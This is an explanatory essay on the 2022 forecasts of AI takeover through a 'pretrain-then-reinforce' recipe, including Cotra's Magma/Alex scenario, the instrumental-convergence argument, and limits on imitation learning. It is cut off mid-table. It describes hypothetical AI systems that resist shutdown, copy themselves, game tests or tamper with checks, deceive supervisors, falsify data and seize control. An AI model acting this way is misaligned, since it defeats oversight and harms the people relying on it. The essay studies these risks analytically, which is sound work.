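# The pretrain-then-reinforce scenario in 2022 forecasts of transformative AI

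## What language models changed in the argument about AI agents

In 2022 several researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, forecast how transformative AI might arrive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) uses a standard definition of transformative AI from the writer Holden Karnofsky: AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The researchers expected such a transition to come from AI that greatly speeds up science and technology. In the most detailed version of the forecast, by Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, a developer first trains a large model to predict text and other data, then trains it further by rewarding success at many difficult tasks. The researchers worried that the second stage would produce systems with goals that nobody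 had intended.

That worry is much older than language models, but for a few years the models had seemed to weaken the case for it somewhat.

### The classic argument

The older argument runs roughly like this:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system pursues some goal, by choosing the actions that it predicts will bring the goal about.
2. For almost any goal, success becomes more likely if the system keeps running and has more money, computing power and other resources.
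3. So the system will tend to avoid shutdown and to gather resources, whatever its goal happens to be.
4. If the goal is not one that people would endorse, and the system is capable enough, its efforts will set it against people, and people may lose.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave an early statement of steps 2 and 3. He called the resulting tendencies "drives" and argued that they appear in advanced systems of any design unless someone deliberately counteracts them. His standard example is a robot with one harmless goal, playing chess. It can't play chess when it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. In the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the same robot, though it bears no malice, also breaks into other machines to copy itself and takes resources without regard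 to whom it hurts.

Bostrom (2012) turned this into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system could have the sole final goal of calculating the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a wide range of final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Even a system with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might have such reasons, because after making them it could keep using resources to check and recheck the count.

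A system's goal hardly matters to whether it prefers to keep running. Suppose it estimates that its goal has probability $p$ of coming about if it keeps running and $q$ if it is switched off. If it picks the likelier route to its goal, it will prefer to keep running whenever $p > q$, whatever the goal is, provided that staying on takes little effort. Bostrom allows that an agent with weak technology, or with rivals as strong as itself, may find that acquiring resources is not worth the effort. Carlsmith makes the same point about effort in people, few of whom devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

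Sharadin raises another objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research group at Utrecht University, objected in *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess positions its designers defined. More computing power would let the program search that space more deeply, but its power cable would still be outside that space.

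This seems right about actual chess programs, but it is much less clear that it helps with a system whose model of the world includes power cables, a case the Utrecht post later raises. The classic argument depends on two conditions that Carlsmith separates. Agentic planning is using a model of the world to make and carry out plans toward objectives. Strategic awareness is the further condition that this model be broad and accurate enough to represent the consequences of gaining or losing power. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

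It also needs step 1, which the early versions more or less stipulate. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it consists of neural networks or theorem provers. Under that definition, every intelligent system has a goal. Carlsmith is more careful. He splits the argument into six premises, and the first two address whether anyone will build strategically aware planners and have strong reasons to. (In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%.) He considers whether one could restate the case for power-seeking without referring to goals and plans, and concludes that the case is strongest when it relies on the expectation that something like planning toward objectives will develop.

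### Tools and agents

Much therefore depends on whether capable AI systems will be agents. People usually contrast agents with tools, and shopping for a television gives an example of each.

A price-comparison site is a tool. A shopper types in a model number, the site lists what shops are charging, and the shopper decides what to do. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* gives an example of an agent. A user asks an AI assistant with a web browser and limited access to their bank account to buy a great TV for a great price. The assistant can search, email a seller to haggle, or write and run code, and it chooses the actions that lead to getting the TV. Karnofsky says that such a system "aims" at an outcome in the same sense that the chess computer Deep Blue aims at checkmate, which doesn't involve consciousness, resentment or ambition. It calculates where each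 move leads and makes the moves that fit a plan for reaching the outcome.

The line between tools and agents is blurrier than the shopping example suggests. Answering a hard question well might require planning which data to gather and which line of reasoning to follow, so a system that only gives advice can still be an agent in Carlsmith's sense. One can also build an agent out of tools. Carlsmith imagines replacing a chief executive with several systems, one of which proposes plans while another predicts their effect on earnings and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. The combined system would have the goal of running a company, even though no single component does.

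Commercial pressure pushes in the same direction. Carlsmith quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who says that people want a map service to get them to their destination, not just give them good directions. But Carlsmith writes that he would be substantially comforted to learn that planning systems have no special advantage at the tasks people want done. Step 1 would then fail for most systems anyone had reason to build.

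### Four ways to train a model to fix a program

Whether a system ends up more like a tool or more like an agent plausibly depends on how its developer trained it. The relevant training methods are easiest to compare on a single task, such as asking a model to fix a short function that averages a list of numbers. The function divides the sum by the length of the list, so an empty list makes it divide by zero and crash.

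**Pretraining** is the first stage of training and usually the largest. The developer collects an enormous body of text, including a great deal of code and many forum threads about broken code. The model reads a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, it minimises

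$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The result is a *base model*. Given the broken function, a base model continues the page in some way that pages like it tend to continue. That might be a corrected function. It might equally be a second user complaining of the same crash, or a confident answer that is wrong, since the web contains plenty of all of these.

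**Imitation learning**, or behavioural cloning, narrows a pretrained model's behaviour by training it on examples of people doing a particular job. For example, the developer pays programmers to repair thousands of functions, records what they write, and trains the model to give those repairs a high probability in the same situations. The mathematics can be exactly the same as in pretraining, but everyone in the new data is doing the job, so the model now answers a request for a fix with a fix. It has learned a *policy*, a mapping from what the system observes to what it does. If the programmers tended to overlook empty lists, the policy will tend to overlook them too.

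**Reinforcement learning** does not use demonstrations. The model writes a repair, a machine runs a set of tests on it, and the repair scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. This score is the *reward*, and training makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely in future. The reward here is *outcome-based*, meaning that it depends on the result of the whole attempt, not on how closely the repair resembles a programmer's or whether each step was sensible. The model can therefore arrive at repairs that no demonstrator wrote. It can also write code that recognises the particular lists used in the tests and returns the expected answers without fixing the program, because that scores 1 too.

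**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** is for work that no automatic test can score, such as whether the explanation that comes with the repair is any use to a beginner. It usually has three steps. The developer starts with demonstrations, as in imitation learning. Next, the model produces pairs of answers and people mark which of the two they prefer. The developer fits a second model to these judgments, a *reward model*, which gives each answer a number $r$. A common choice is to fit the numbers so that

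$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The last step is reinforcement learning with $r$ as the reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained on the demonstrations. In early 2022, OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that it had trained with these steps in this order.

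### A predictor with nothing to want

GPT-3, released in 2020, was a base model. It could write passable essays and short working programs, and to many people who used it or read about it, it looked nothing like Omohundro's chess robot.

Part of the reason is how the models are trained. Training rewards a chess program for the outcome of the game, which its moves affect. In pretraining, a language model predicts text that already exists, and it is scored only on how much probability it gave to the next token. A prediction can't earn a better score through its effects on the world, so on the face of it, pretraining gives the model no reason to develop preferences about those effects.

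The behaviour of base models fitted this picture. An agent with a goal should pursue it from many different starting points, whereas a base model continues whatever prompt it is given. If the broken averaging function appears under the heading "Common beginner mistakes", the most likely continuation may be a second broken function, because that is what such a page would contain. Carlsmith gives the example of a prompt that announces an excellent business plan. A system like GPT-3 will write the plan, but he counts this as planning only if the system chose those words to advance some objective of its own. Some writers came to describe base models as simulators, which can write like many different people without sharing any of their aims.

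This seemed to weaken the classic argument, which had assumed that capability and goal-pursuit go together. Carlsmith notes that it was unclear whether systems like GPT-3 did any high-level planning, though one might have expected writing complex code to require it. He thinks inferences of the form "people use ability Y for this task, so an AI will need Y as well" have a poor track record. If prediction alone could be scaled up until it did useful science, transformative AI might be a tool in every respect that mattered.

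Even then, it was debatable how reassuring this was. A model's outputs do not show what computation produced them, and Carlsmith allows that optimising a model hard enough to predict text could lead it to plan internally, without its designers intending this or being able to tell. He puts less weight on that possibility than on the usefulness of planners, and a model that planned how to predict well might still have no goals for the outside world.

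His other point looks stronger, because training on large amounts of internet text tends to teach a system about its strategic situation. The text is full of information about computers, money and institutions, and about how people switch machines off. The Utrecht objection worked for chess programs because they model only the board, but language models also model the world beyond it. Even if pretraining did not give them goals, it gave them much of the knowledge that would make goals dangerous.

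Nobody expected developers to stop at pretraining. Base models are awkward to use, as the averaging function shows, and by 2022 developers were already using further training to turn them into products. Reinforcement learning scores a model on the results of its actions, which pretraining never does. Karnofsky expected that if developers kept pushing systems toward more ambitious and open-ended tasks, they would end up with systems best described as having aims. One could also expect further training to have a much milder effect and leave a predictor that was simply better at producing the kind of text people asked for. The question in 2022 was whether training a language model to succeed at tasks would bring back the goal-directed behaviour that the classic argument had assumed.

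## The training recipe assumed in 2022 and the argument built on it

Cotra argued that training a model to succeed at tasks would probably bring goal-directed behaviour back, and that the result would be very dangerous if developers took no special precautions. Her July 2022 post, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to automate scientific research. The story ends with an AI takeover, in which copies of Alex seize control from people, possibly by force. Cotra describes the training in enough detail to compare it with what real developers do.

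Magma wants Alex to do remote research and development work, which includes everything a scientist could do from a desk with an ordinary computer, such as reading papers, emailing colleagues, using design software and training more machine-learning models. For simplicity, Cotra assumes Alex sees an image of a computer screen and responds with a keystroke or mouse movement, though she expects a real system would use formats better suited to machines.

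### How Magma trains Alex

Training starts with pretraining, as it did for GPT-3, except that Alex learns to predict video and other data as well as text.

Magma then trains Alex to imitate people at a computer. Given a series of screens, Alex learns to produce the keystroke a person would have made. Cotra suggests that the data could come from screen captures and keystroke logs on Magma employees' laptops. After this stage, Alex does roughly the sorts of things that people do on computers. The later reinforcement learning depends on this, because a model that hits keys at random will practically never write a program that passes its tests, leaving no successes to reinforce.

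The final stage is reinforcement learning, which Cotra divides into *episodes*. An episode is one long attempt at something, such as a game of chess, and it consists of many timesteps. At each timestep Alex observes the screen, takes an action (which may be to do nothing), observes the result and sometimes receives a reward. Training pushes Alex to maximise the discounted sum of the rewards still to come in the episode. In standard notation, at step $t$ of an episode that ends at step $T$, the sum is

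$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k},$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward at step $t+k$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Cotra gives no value for $\gamma$, but if it were 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away would count for about 37% as much as an immediate one. An early action can therefore earn credit for a success that comes much later, which is how this kind of training can teach a model to plan. Rewards after the end of the episode don't enter the sum at all.

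Magma's engineers choose tasks that they hope will make Alex good at the novel problems that come up in research. Cotra gives these examples:

| Task | What raises the reward | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics puzzles | A quick answer that people judge correct or nearly so | A slow or wrong answer |
| Chess, StarCraft, Go, poker | A high score, a good chance of winning, play that experts find sensible | Cheating, which may earn much less than an honest loss |
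| Writing software | Efficient code in a style that reviewers like | Bugs that a compiler or a reviewer finds |
| Answering questions | Evaluators believe the answer is true or helpful | Evaluators believe it is false, overconfident or unhelpful |
| Business advice | Ideas that sound promising and go well when people try them | Illegal or immoral plans |

People supply only part of this reward. For a game, the evaluators might use the score. Cotra compares Alex to an employee whose boss has the final say on their work but relies heavily on sales figures to judge it. She still calls the recipe *human feedback on diverse tasks*, or HFDT, because she expected human judgment to be essential and researchers disagreed about that part. By her account, many of them already thought that fully automated rewards carried a high risk of misalignment, but were mostly optimistic about human feedback.

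Cotra used the word "baseline" for the version of HFDT that relies only on techniques with a record of producing leading models. Developers had trained GPT-3 by prediction, and DeepMind had used imitation as a first step in training AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. Developers had also used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to follow instructions and to answer questions by searching the web, and they had used automated rewards in video games for longer. Alex would be new in the difficulty and variety of its tasks, the scale and quality of its data, and the size of its model. Cotra thought that a team with a suitable untrained network, enough computing power and the money for a huge amount of human labour could start on something like Alex right away.

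She assumes that after this training, Alex can apply a broad understanding of the world to unfamiliar situations and make creative plans for open-ended goals.

She argues that training pushes language models towards this understanding more than it does game-playing systems such as AlphaStar, which arguably memorise large numbers of move sequences. A language model has to predict many genres of text very accurately, and since it can't memorise them all, it does better by learning how causes lead to effects and how people think. Harder data and then varied tasks push Alex further in the same direction.

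Cotra's case for planning is more direct. Research requires planning, so Magma would deliberately fill the curriculum with tasks that reward it. This departs from the classic argument, in which Omohundro defined intelligence so that every intelligent system pursued goals, whereas Magma's model plans because Magma chose to train it to.

Magma then deploys Alex, perhaps as millions of copies, and keeps training it on results such as the efficiency of the chips it designs or the money it earns per day. The copies improve the chips and software they run on, which makes more and better copies possible. The people in charge understand the details less and less and end up rewarding crude signs of success, such as rising profits. Cotra argues that at some point seizing control would serve the copies better than continuing to please people.

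### Three assumptions, only one of them a forecast

Cotra's conclusion is conditional. She claims that takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold.

The **racing forward** assumption is that AI companies try to build the most powerful models they can and don't stop before the models could defeat all of humanity. Cotra says she makes this assumption to clarify what would happen without special efforts, not because she thinks it must be true. She thinks companies and countries could coordinate to be more careful, but only with a lot of preparation. Many safety researchers hope developers will pause in time. Cotra is less optimistic because she expects that someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will try to race ahead and that everyone else will feel pressure to do the same.

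**HFDT scales far.** Cotra assumes that training larger models on more and harder tasks, with no change to the overall strategy, eventually produces models that can advance frontier science by themselves. She considers this plausible enough to examine but explicitly does not defend it. It could fail, she notes, if the necessary model is far too large to afford, if developers can't create enough hard and varied tasks, or if the optimisation runs into trouble. One could add that in 2022 human feedback had worked mainly on short tasks where it was frequent and accurate, while a research project can run for months before anyone knows whether the idea was any good. That worry is weaker in fields like mathematics, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

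The **naive safety effort** assumption is that companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday use, but take only basic and obvious measures against AI takeover. Magma's researchers look for bad behaviour, adjust the training data or rewards to discourage it, and then test whether it has gone away. Cotra again doesn't claim that real companies will be this careless, but she says that if the racing forward assumption holds, this one may in effect hold too, because the least cautious developers would be in front.

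"HFDT scales far" is the only assumption that is a forecast about technology, and it is the one she doesn't argue for. To get an overall probability of takeover, one would have to multiply the probability in her conclusion by the probability that all three assumptions hold. A reader who thinks the assumptions are unlikely can still accept everything she says about Alex.

Cotra also says that the scenario is not the future she thinks most likely. She expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and years of continuous training with no sharp line between deploying one model and training the next. In the story, Magma instead trains Alex from scratch in one enormous run, keeps it in a sealed laboratory until it is ready, and then releases it into a world that earlier AI has barely changed. The story also sets aside the possibility that Alex escapes during training, which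 Cotra considers plausible.

She studied this scenario, despite thinking it unlikely, partly because transformative AI might come soon. She thought it could plausibly arrive in the next 15 to 30 years, and put the probability of its arriving within ten years, by any route, at more than 5%. If it came sooner, it was more likely to come from something like baseline HFDT, and people would have less time to develop safer methods. She also expected the central points about Alex to apply to the messier futures she thought more probable. Some researchers she had met found the scenario more likely than she did but less dangerous, so an argument about this scenario in particular might persuade some of them.

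### What falls outside the recipe

Some approaches to transformative AI don't use human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT). A developer could train many small, specialised models and chain them together, as in the researcher Eric Drexler's proposal for "comprehensive AI services". This proposal spreads planning ability across models that can't individually plan well outside a narrow area. A developer could also use only automated rewards, or write the system by hand instead of training it.

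Cotra excludes two more families of methods from the baseline version because nobody had yet used them to train a leading model. One is feedback on a model's internal computation. Baseline HFDT rewards actions and their results, but if researchers could read what a network is computing, they could also reward or penalise that. A cruder method would penalise a model for taking a long time to answer, on the theory that lying takes extra work.

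The other is advanced forms of debate, amplification and similar methods, which aim to help people supervise models that know more than they do. In debate, one system argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a person judges between them. The boundary is fuzzy. Cotra notes that WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, arguably already gave its human evaluators a simple kind of help. She means to exclude only versions strong enough to reliably prevent a model in training from deceiving its supervisors. Excluding those is reasonable in an argument about the path of least resistance, but it means her conclusion has little bearing on a developer who gets such methods to work.

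In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, an undated call for research proposals, Cotra explains why she thought automated rewards were riskier than human judgment. A capable model trained to maximise quarterly profit might find that the easiest way is to steal, or to manipulate whoever keeps the accounts. A person who looks at the model's actions can at least penalise blatant theft, but not theft they don't recognise. If they penalise everything they don't understand, the model becomes much less useful and may lose out to rivals trained on profit alone. So the human feedback that Cotra concentrates on is the option she regards as safer.

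### Karnofsky's and Ngo's versions

A month after Cotra's post, Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, reused Magma and HFDT in a series he called "nearcasting". A nearcast tries to answer strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming, without predicting, that the key events will happen very soon, or in a world otherwise very much like today's. This makes the questions more concrete, because they can be asked about known techniques.

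In Karnofsky's nearcast, Magma has good reason to think it can develop transformative AI within a year, and it has between six months and two years to set up special safety measures before a less careful rival is likely to deploy something similar. He calls HFDT the "default straight-line path" and assumes for the exercise that it would produce systems that try to overpower humanity. But he drops the assumption of a naive safety effort. His Magma takes the danger seriously and looks for ways to reduce it, and he concludes that the risk is serious but not inevitable.

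His training example is also shorter than Cotra's. A person describes a program in ordinary language and the model writes it. People then use tests and their own judgment to assess whether the code is readable, works as intended and has no unwanted effects. The model might do better by tampering with the development environment so that the code seems to perform well. If nobody notices, the reward strengthens the model's tendency to look for such tricks.

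In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, also published in August, Ngo (2022) gives a more academic version. Ngo, then at OpenAI, describes a single network with more than one output. One predicts the next observation in large amounts of data of several kinds. Another produces actions and learns by reinforcement on a wide range of tasks, using ordinary language and computer interfaces, with rewards from both human feedback and automated evaluations. Training continues until the system matches or exceeds people on most of the tasks, at which point Ngo counts it as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Unlike Cotra, he includes no separate imitation stage.

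Ngo expects misaligned goals to develop in three phases. First, the system learns to plan toward outcomes that tend to go with reward. Then, once it can reason about its own training, it learns to pursue unwanted goals deceptively while still scoring well. Finally, once it is too capable for people to supervise, its goals expand to include gaining power on a large scale. Ngo stresses that a system's goals are different from the reward function that shaped them. If a developer rewards a model for scientific findings, the model may come to value results that look compelling, and falsify data to get them.

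Ngo doesn't forecast dates himself. He cites a survey in which leading researchers gave a median estimate of 2059 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks, so his version doesn't depend on transformative AI coming soon.

These three forecasts are not independent. Karnofsky takes his background assumptions from Cotra and says he drew heavily on conversations with her, and Ngo says he follows her in using an illustrative training process. Their agreement mainly shows that several people close to the field found the same scenario persuasive.

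### The argument as a list of premises

Cotra doesn't number her argument like this, and the three writers put their weight in different places, but what they share can be written as five premises. Suppose that developers race forward and that the recipe scales. Then:

1. **Imitation is not enough.** Transformative research takes abilities that a model can't get from imitating people, so developers will add reinforcement learning on hard tasks.
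2. **Reinforcement learning changes the model substantially.** It creates abilities and tendencies that the base model lacked, and does more than bring out what pretraining had already put there.
3. **It favours playing the training game.** A model that works out what will earn reward and does it, even where it knows that the designers intended something else, scores higher than an honest and obedient model.
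4. **What the model learns has broad scope.** It acquires goals that apply across many tasks and over long periods, and not only habits that particular kinds of task trigger.
5. **Ordinary safety work does not prevent takeover.** Correcting the bad behaviour that people can see leaves those goals in place, and they eventually lead the system to take control.

If all five premises are true, takeover is the likely result. Premises 1 to 4 replace a single assumption in the classic argument, that a capable system pursues some goal. The newer argument is longer but much easier to test, because most of its premises concern things researchers can try on actual models.

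Cotra spends the most effort on playing the training game and on the failure of ordinary safety work. She offers very little support for the claim that imitation is not enough, and stipulates that Magma would not be satisfied with a model that does what a person would do. Ngo points out that the line between reinforcement learning and other training can be very blurry, and that a model could pick up goals by copying experts who have them. He therefore doubts that avoiding reinforcement learning would make a big difference to safety, except by slowing progress. If he is right, rejecting premise 1 is less reassuring than it seems.

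An argument with five premises is also weaker than it seems when read as a story. If someone gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming that the earlier ones are true, the probability that all five are true is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because evidence for one premise is often evidence for another, so a person who comes to accept one should probably raise their estimate of the rest. The conclusion may also hold even if some of the premises are false. Cotra's main story is that Alex wants reward, but she argues that escaping human control would also better serve most other motives it might end up with. Her conclusion can therefore hold even if she is wrong about exactly what Alex wants, though probably not if Alex wants nothing beyond the task in front of it.

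### How far present training matches the recipe

By 2026 some leading developers were training models much as Cotra had described. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reports that it pretrained the larger of two new models on 33 trillion tokens of text and code. It then trained specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, each by fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Developers usually fine-tune on demonstrations, so the order is the same as Alex's, with prediction first, then imitation, then reinforcement.

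The work has also moved onto computers, as Cotra supposed, though models use typed commands more than pictures of a screen. DeepSeek built a system that simultaneously runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, closed-off computing environments in which a model can execute commands and handle files. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes fine-tuning on more than 290 billion tokens to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The developers then train it in several agent frameworks so that it doesn't depend on the quirks of any one.

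The biggest departure from the recipe is the source of the reward. Cotra expected human judgment to be central. Developers now rely heavily on a method that *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training after pretraining, calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program, rather than a person or a learned judge, checks the outcome, as the tests did for the averaging function.

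DeepSeek uses rules and test cases of this kind wherever a task is easy to check. For tasks that are hard to check, it dropped the usual reward model and has the model being trained grade attempts against written rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the model's grading along with its other work. By DeepSeek's own assessment, this method needs few human annotations and gives very robust scores. *QUEST* (2026), on training agents to do web research, describes something similar for open-ended questions. The system bases one reward on how the agent's answer compares with a reference answer and adds another for claims that the cited sources support.

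DeepSeek's method narrowly counts as HFDT, though this depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Cotra allowed rewards from game engines and other models, and excluded only training with entirely automated rewards. DeepSeek still uses some human annotation, though very little.

The change affects the argument more than the label. Much of Cotra's case for premise 3 is that people have biases, such as political opinions and a liking for flattery, that a model can learn to exploit. A program that checks a sum has none of these. But Cotra thought simple automated measures were more dangerous than human judgment, because nobody looks at how the model achieved its score. Her example was profit, which a model can raise by acting on the world in many different ways. A checker for mathematics problems leaves far less room for that, and software tests are somewhere in between. The *IQuest-Q1*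 developers penalize "reward hacking", which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the checks, so they evidently regard it as an ordinary problem to manage.

DeepSeek also departs from Cotra's picture of a single model that learns everything in one run. It had previously used a mixed stage of reinforcement learning, but for V4 it replaced this stage with a way of merging more than ten specialists into one model. That is closer to the division of labour in her mainline view, except that users still get one general model at the end. The merging works by a kind of imitation. The final model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward those that the specialists would give, by minimising

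$$\sum_i w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the final model, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, $w_i$ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

None of these papers is direct evidence about how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their models. But DeepSeek's method complicates the contrast between imitation and reinforcement that premise 1 depends on. The last major step in training V4 is imitation, and the models it imitates got their skills partly from reinforcement learning.

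## Why imitating people was thought insufficient for long tasks

Writers who accept premise 1, that imitation is not enough and developers will have to add reinforcement learning, tend to rely on some mixture of three arguments:

1. Nobody can demonstrate superhuman work, so a model that copies people can't learn to do it.
2. A copy makes small errors, and over a long task the errors compound until the attempt fails.
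3. A developer who wants results will train on results, however good imitation is.

These arguments are independent of each other. Compounding errors have a known remedy that doesn't involve reward. The argument about what developers want could hold even if imitation worked quite well, as long as training on results worked better.

### Nobody to copy

Since an imitator picks up its demonstrators' oversights along with their skills, their ability looks like a ceiling on the model's.

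Plenty of useful work lies below that ceiling, and in 2022 DeepMind had already trained one generalist, Gato, by imitation alone. Transformative research may not require going above it either. Cotra wants Magma's models to be far more capable than humans "at least collectively", and running many copies could achieve that. In her scenario, deploying Alex multiplies the supply of top-tier talent by orders of magnitude, which is enough to pack decades of innovation into months. Magma can run so many copies because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. A million faithful imitations of a good chemist, running day and night, might be transformative even if none were better than the best scientists.

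The bigger difficulty may be that good research leaves little record of the thinking behind it for a model to imitate. A keystroke log shows what a chemist typed, but not the weeks of thinking that came before. Cotra similarly noted in August 2022 that most of the reasoning behind a piece of code shows up in the code itself, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. If she is right, imitation should work better in software than in laboratory science.

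The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a ceiling altogether. He argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what people write can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Its author picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is extremely hard when the primes are large. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to report what happened, while the model has to work it out in advance. People also spend hours or days polishing text that a model must predict on the fly, one token at a time.

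Readers who commented on the post mostly accepted that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. Several disputed Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that the task is harder than being a human. A task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done, and predicting the internet almost perfectly is a far higher standard than living as a typical person. The best possible score on an objective is also a poor guide to what a network of limited size will achieve. So the argument shows that the objective doesn't limit prediction to human ability, but it gives no reason to expect any particular model to exceed that level.

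There is a second gap, between what a model can predict and what it will produce. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a man well enough to guess which mistakes he will make. She may be much cleverer than he is, but when she plays him, she makes his mistakes. In the same way, a brilliant predictor that continues a mediocre scientist's notebook should write mediocre science. A developer who wants the brilliance has to get it out somehow, and reinforcement learning is an obvious thing to try. (Whether it then does anything beyond getting it out is the subject of premise 2.)

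A model trained only to imitate people sometimes outperforms them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict the moves in human chess games, using only games between players below a certain rating. Models trained on players rated no higher than 1000 played at around 1500.

The trick is to have the model favour its likeliest move. Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, and the rest split evenly between two bad ones. A perfect copy of the group plays the best move 40% of the time. But a developer can sharpen the model's probabilities $p(a)$ with a setting called the temperature, $\tau$:

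$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau = 0.1$ the model plays the best move about 90% of the time, and as $\tau$ approaches zero this rises to 100%. A low $\tau$ in effect has the players vote on each move, so their individual blunders cancel out.

That only works when people make different blunders. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players in the same way, apparently because the players' moves were less varied. The method would do even worse in a field where everybody holds the same wrong theory, since the vote would go to that theory. I expect this method to turn a crowd of decent researchers into one careful researcher, which would be very useful, but not to supply an idea that none of them had.

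A model can also learn about results without reinforcement learning. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a sequence model on recordings of games and simulated robots. Before each action, they inserted the total reward that the recorded attempt went on to earn. The model learned to predict the recorded actions, as in ordinary imitation, but it could use this reward to do so. To use the trained model, one enters a high reward and lets it predict the actions that follow.

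For a situation $s$, an action $a$ and a total reward $R$, the model is estimating

$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto P(a \mid s)\, P(R \mid s, a).$$

When a model trained to imitate people is asked for a particular reward, its chance of taking an action is proportional to how often the demonstrators took that action, multiplied by how often that reward followed when they did. Asking for a high reward therefore shifts the model towards actions that worked, but not towards actions nobody tried, because the first factor is then zero. Over a long task, though, the model can sometimes combine the good parts of several mediocre attempts.

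The method also fails to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose one action always earns 5 points, and another earns 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If someone asks for 10 points, the model will always choose the gamble, because only the gamble has ever produced 10. It will average 1 point when it could have averaged 5. Asking for a high score can also make cheating more likely, if the recordings include repairs to the averaging function that scored well by recognising the test lists. So a developer could use this method to avoid reinforcement learning and still have the problem of cheating.

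### Errors that compound

Robotics researchers were studying the second argument long before language models could use a computer. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a competent driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost nothing about what to do at the edge of the road. Eventually the program drifts towards the edge, where it has little to copy, so it steers badly and drifts further.

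Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get, starting from an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell. Let a task last $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi^*)$ be the expert's expected total cost and $J(\hat\pi)$ the learner's. Finally, let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice, measured in the situations that the *expert* gets into. Then

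$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon.$$

The factor of $T^2$ arises because the learner has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil all the steps that follow.

With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost could be as high as $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$, out of a possible 100. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the figure would be 0.1. At 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, the maximum cost for any policy, so it no longer guarantees anything.

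This is a worst case, but not a wildly unrealistic one. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Their formula fits a sequence of yes-or-no answers where one error makes every later answer wrong until a second error reverses them back. For the same $T$ and $\varepsilon$, the formula gives about 4.7 wrong answers on average, nearly half the bound.

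Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is to show the learner what to do in the situations it gets itself into. First the learner copies the expert's recordings. Then it attempts the task, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. The researchers add these corrections to the data, retrain the learner on all of it, and repeat. In the driving example, the training data now include many examples of what to do at the edge of the road.

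If a policy's error rate on its *own* situations is $\varepsilon$, the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, this gives:

| How the learner trains | Limit on the extra cost |
|---|---|
| Copying recordings only | 10 |
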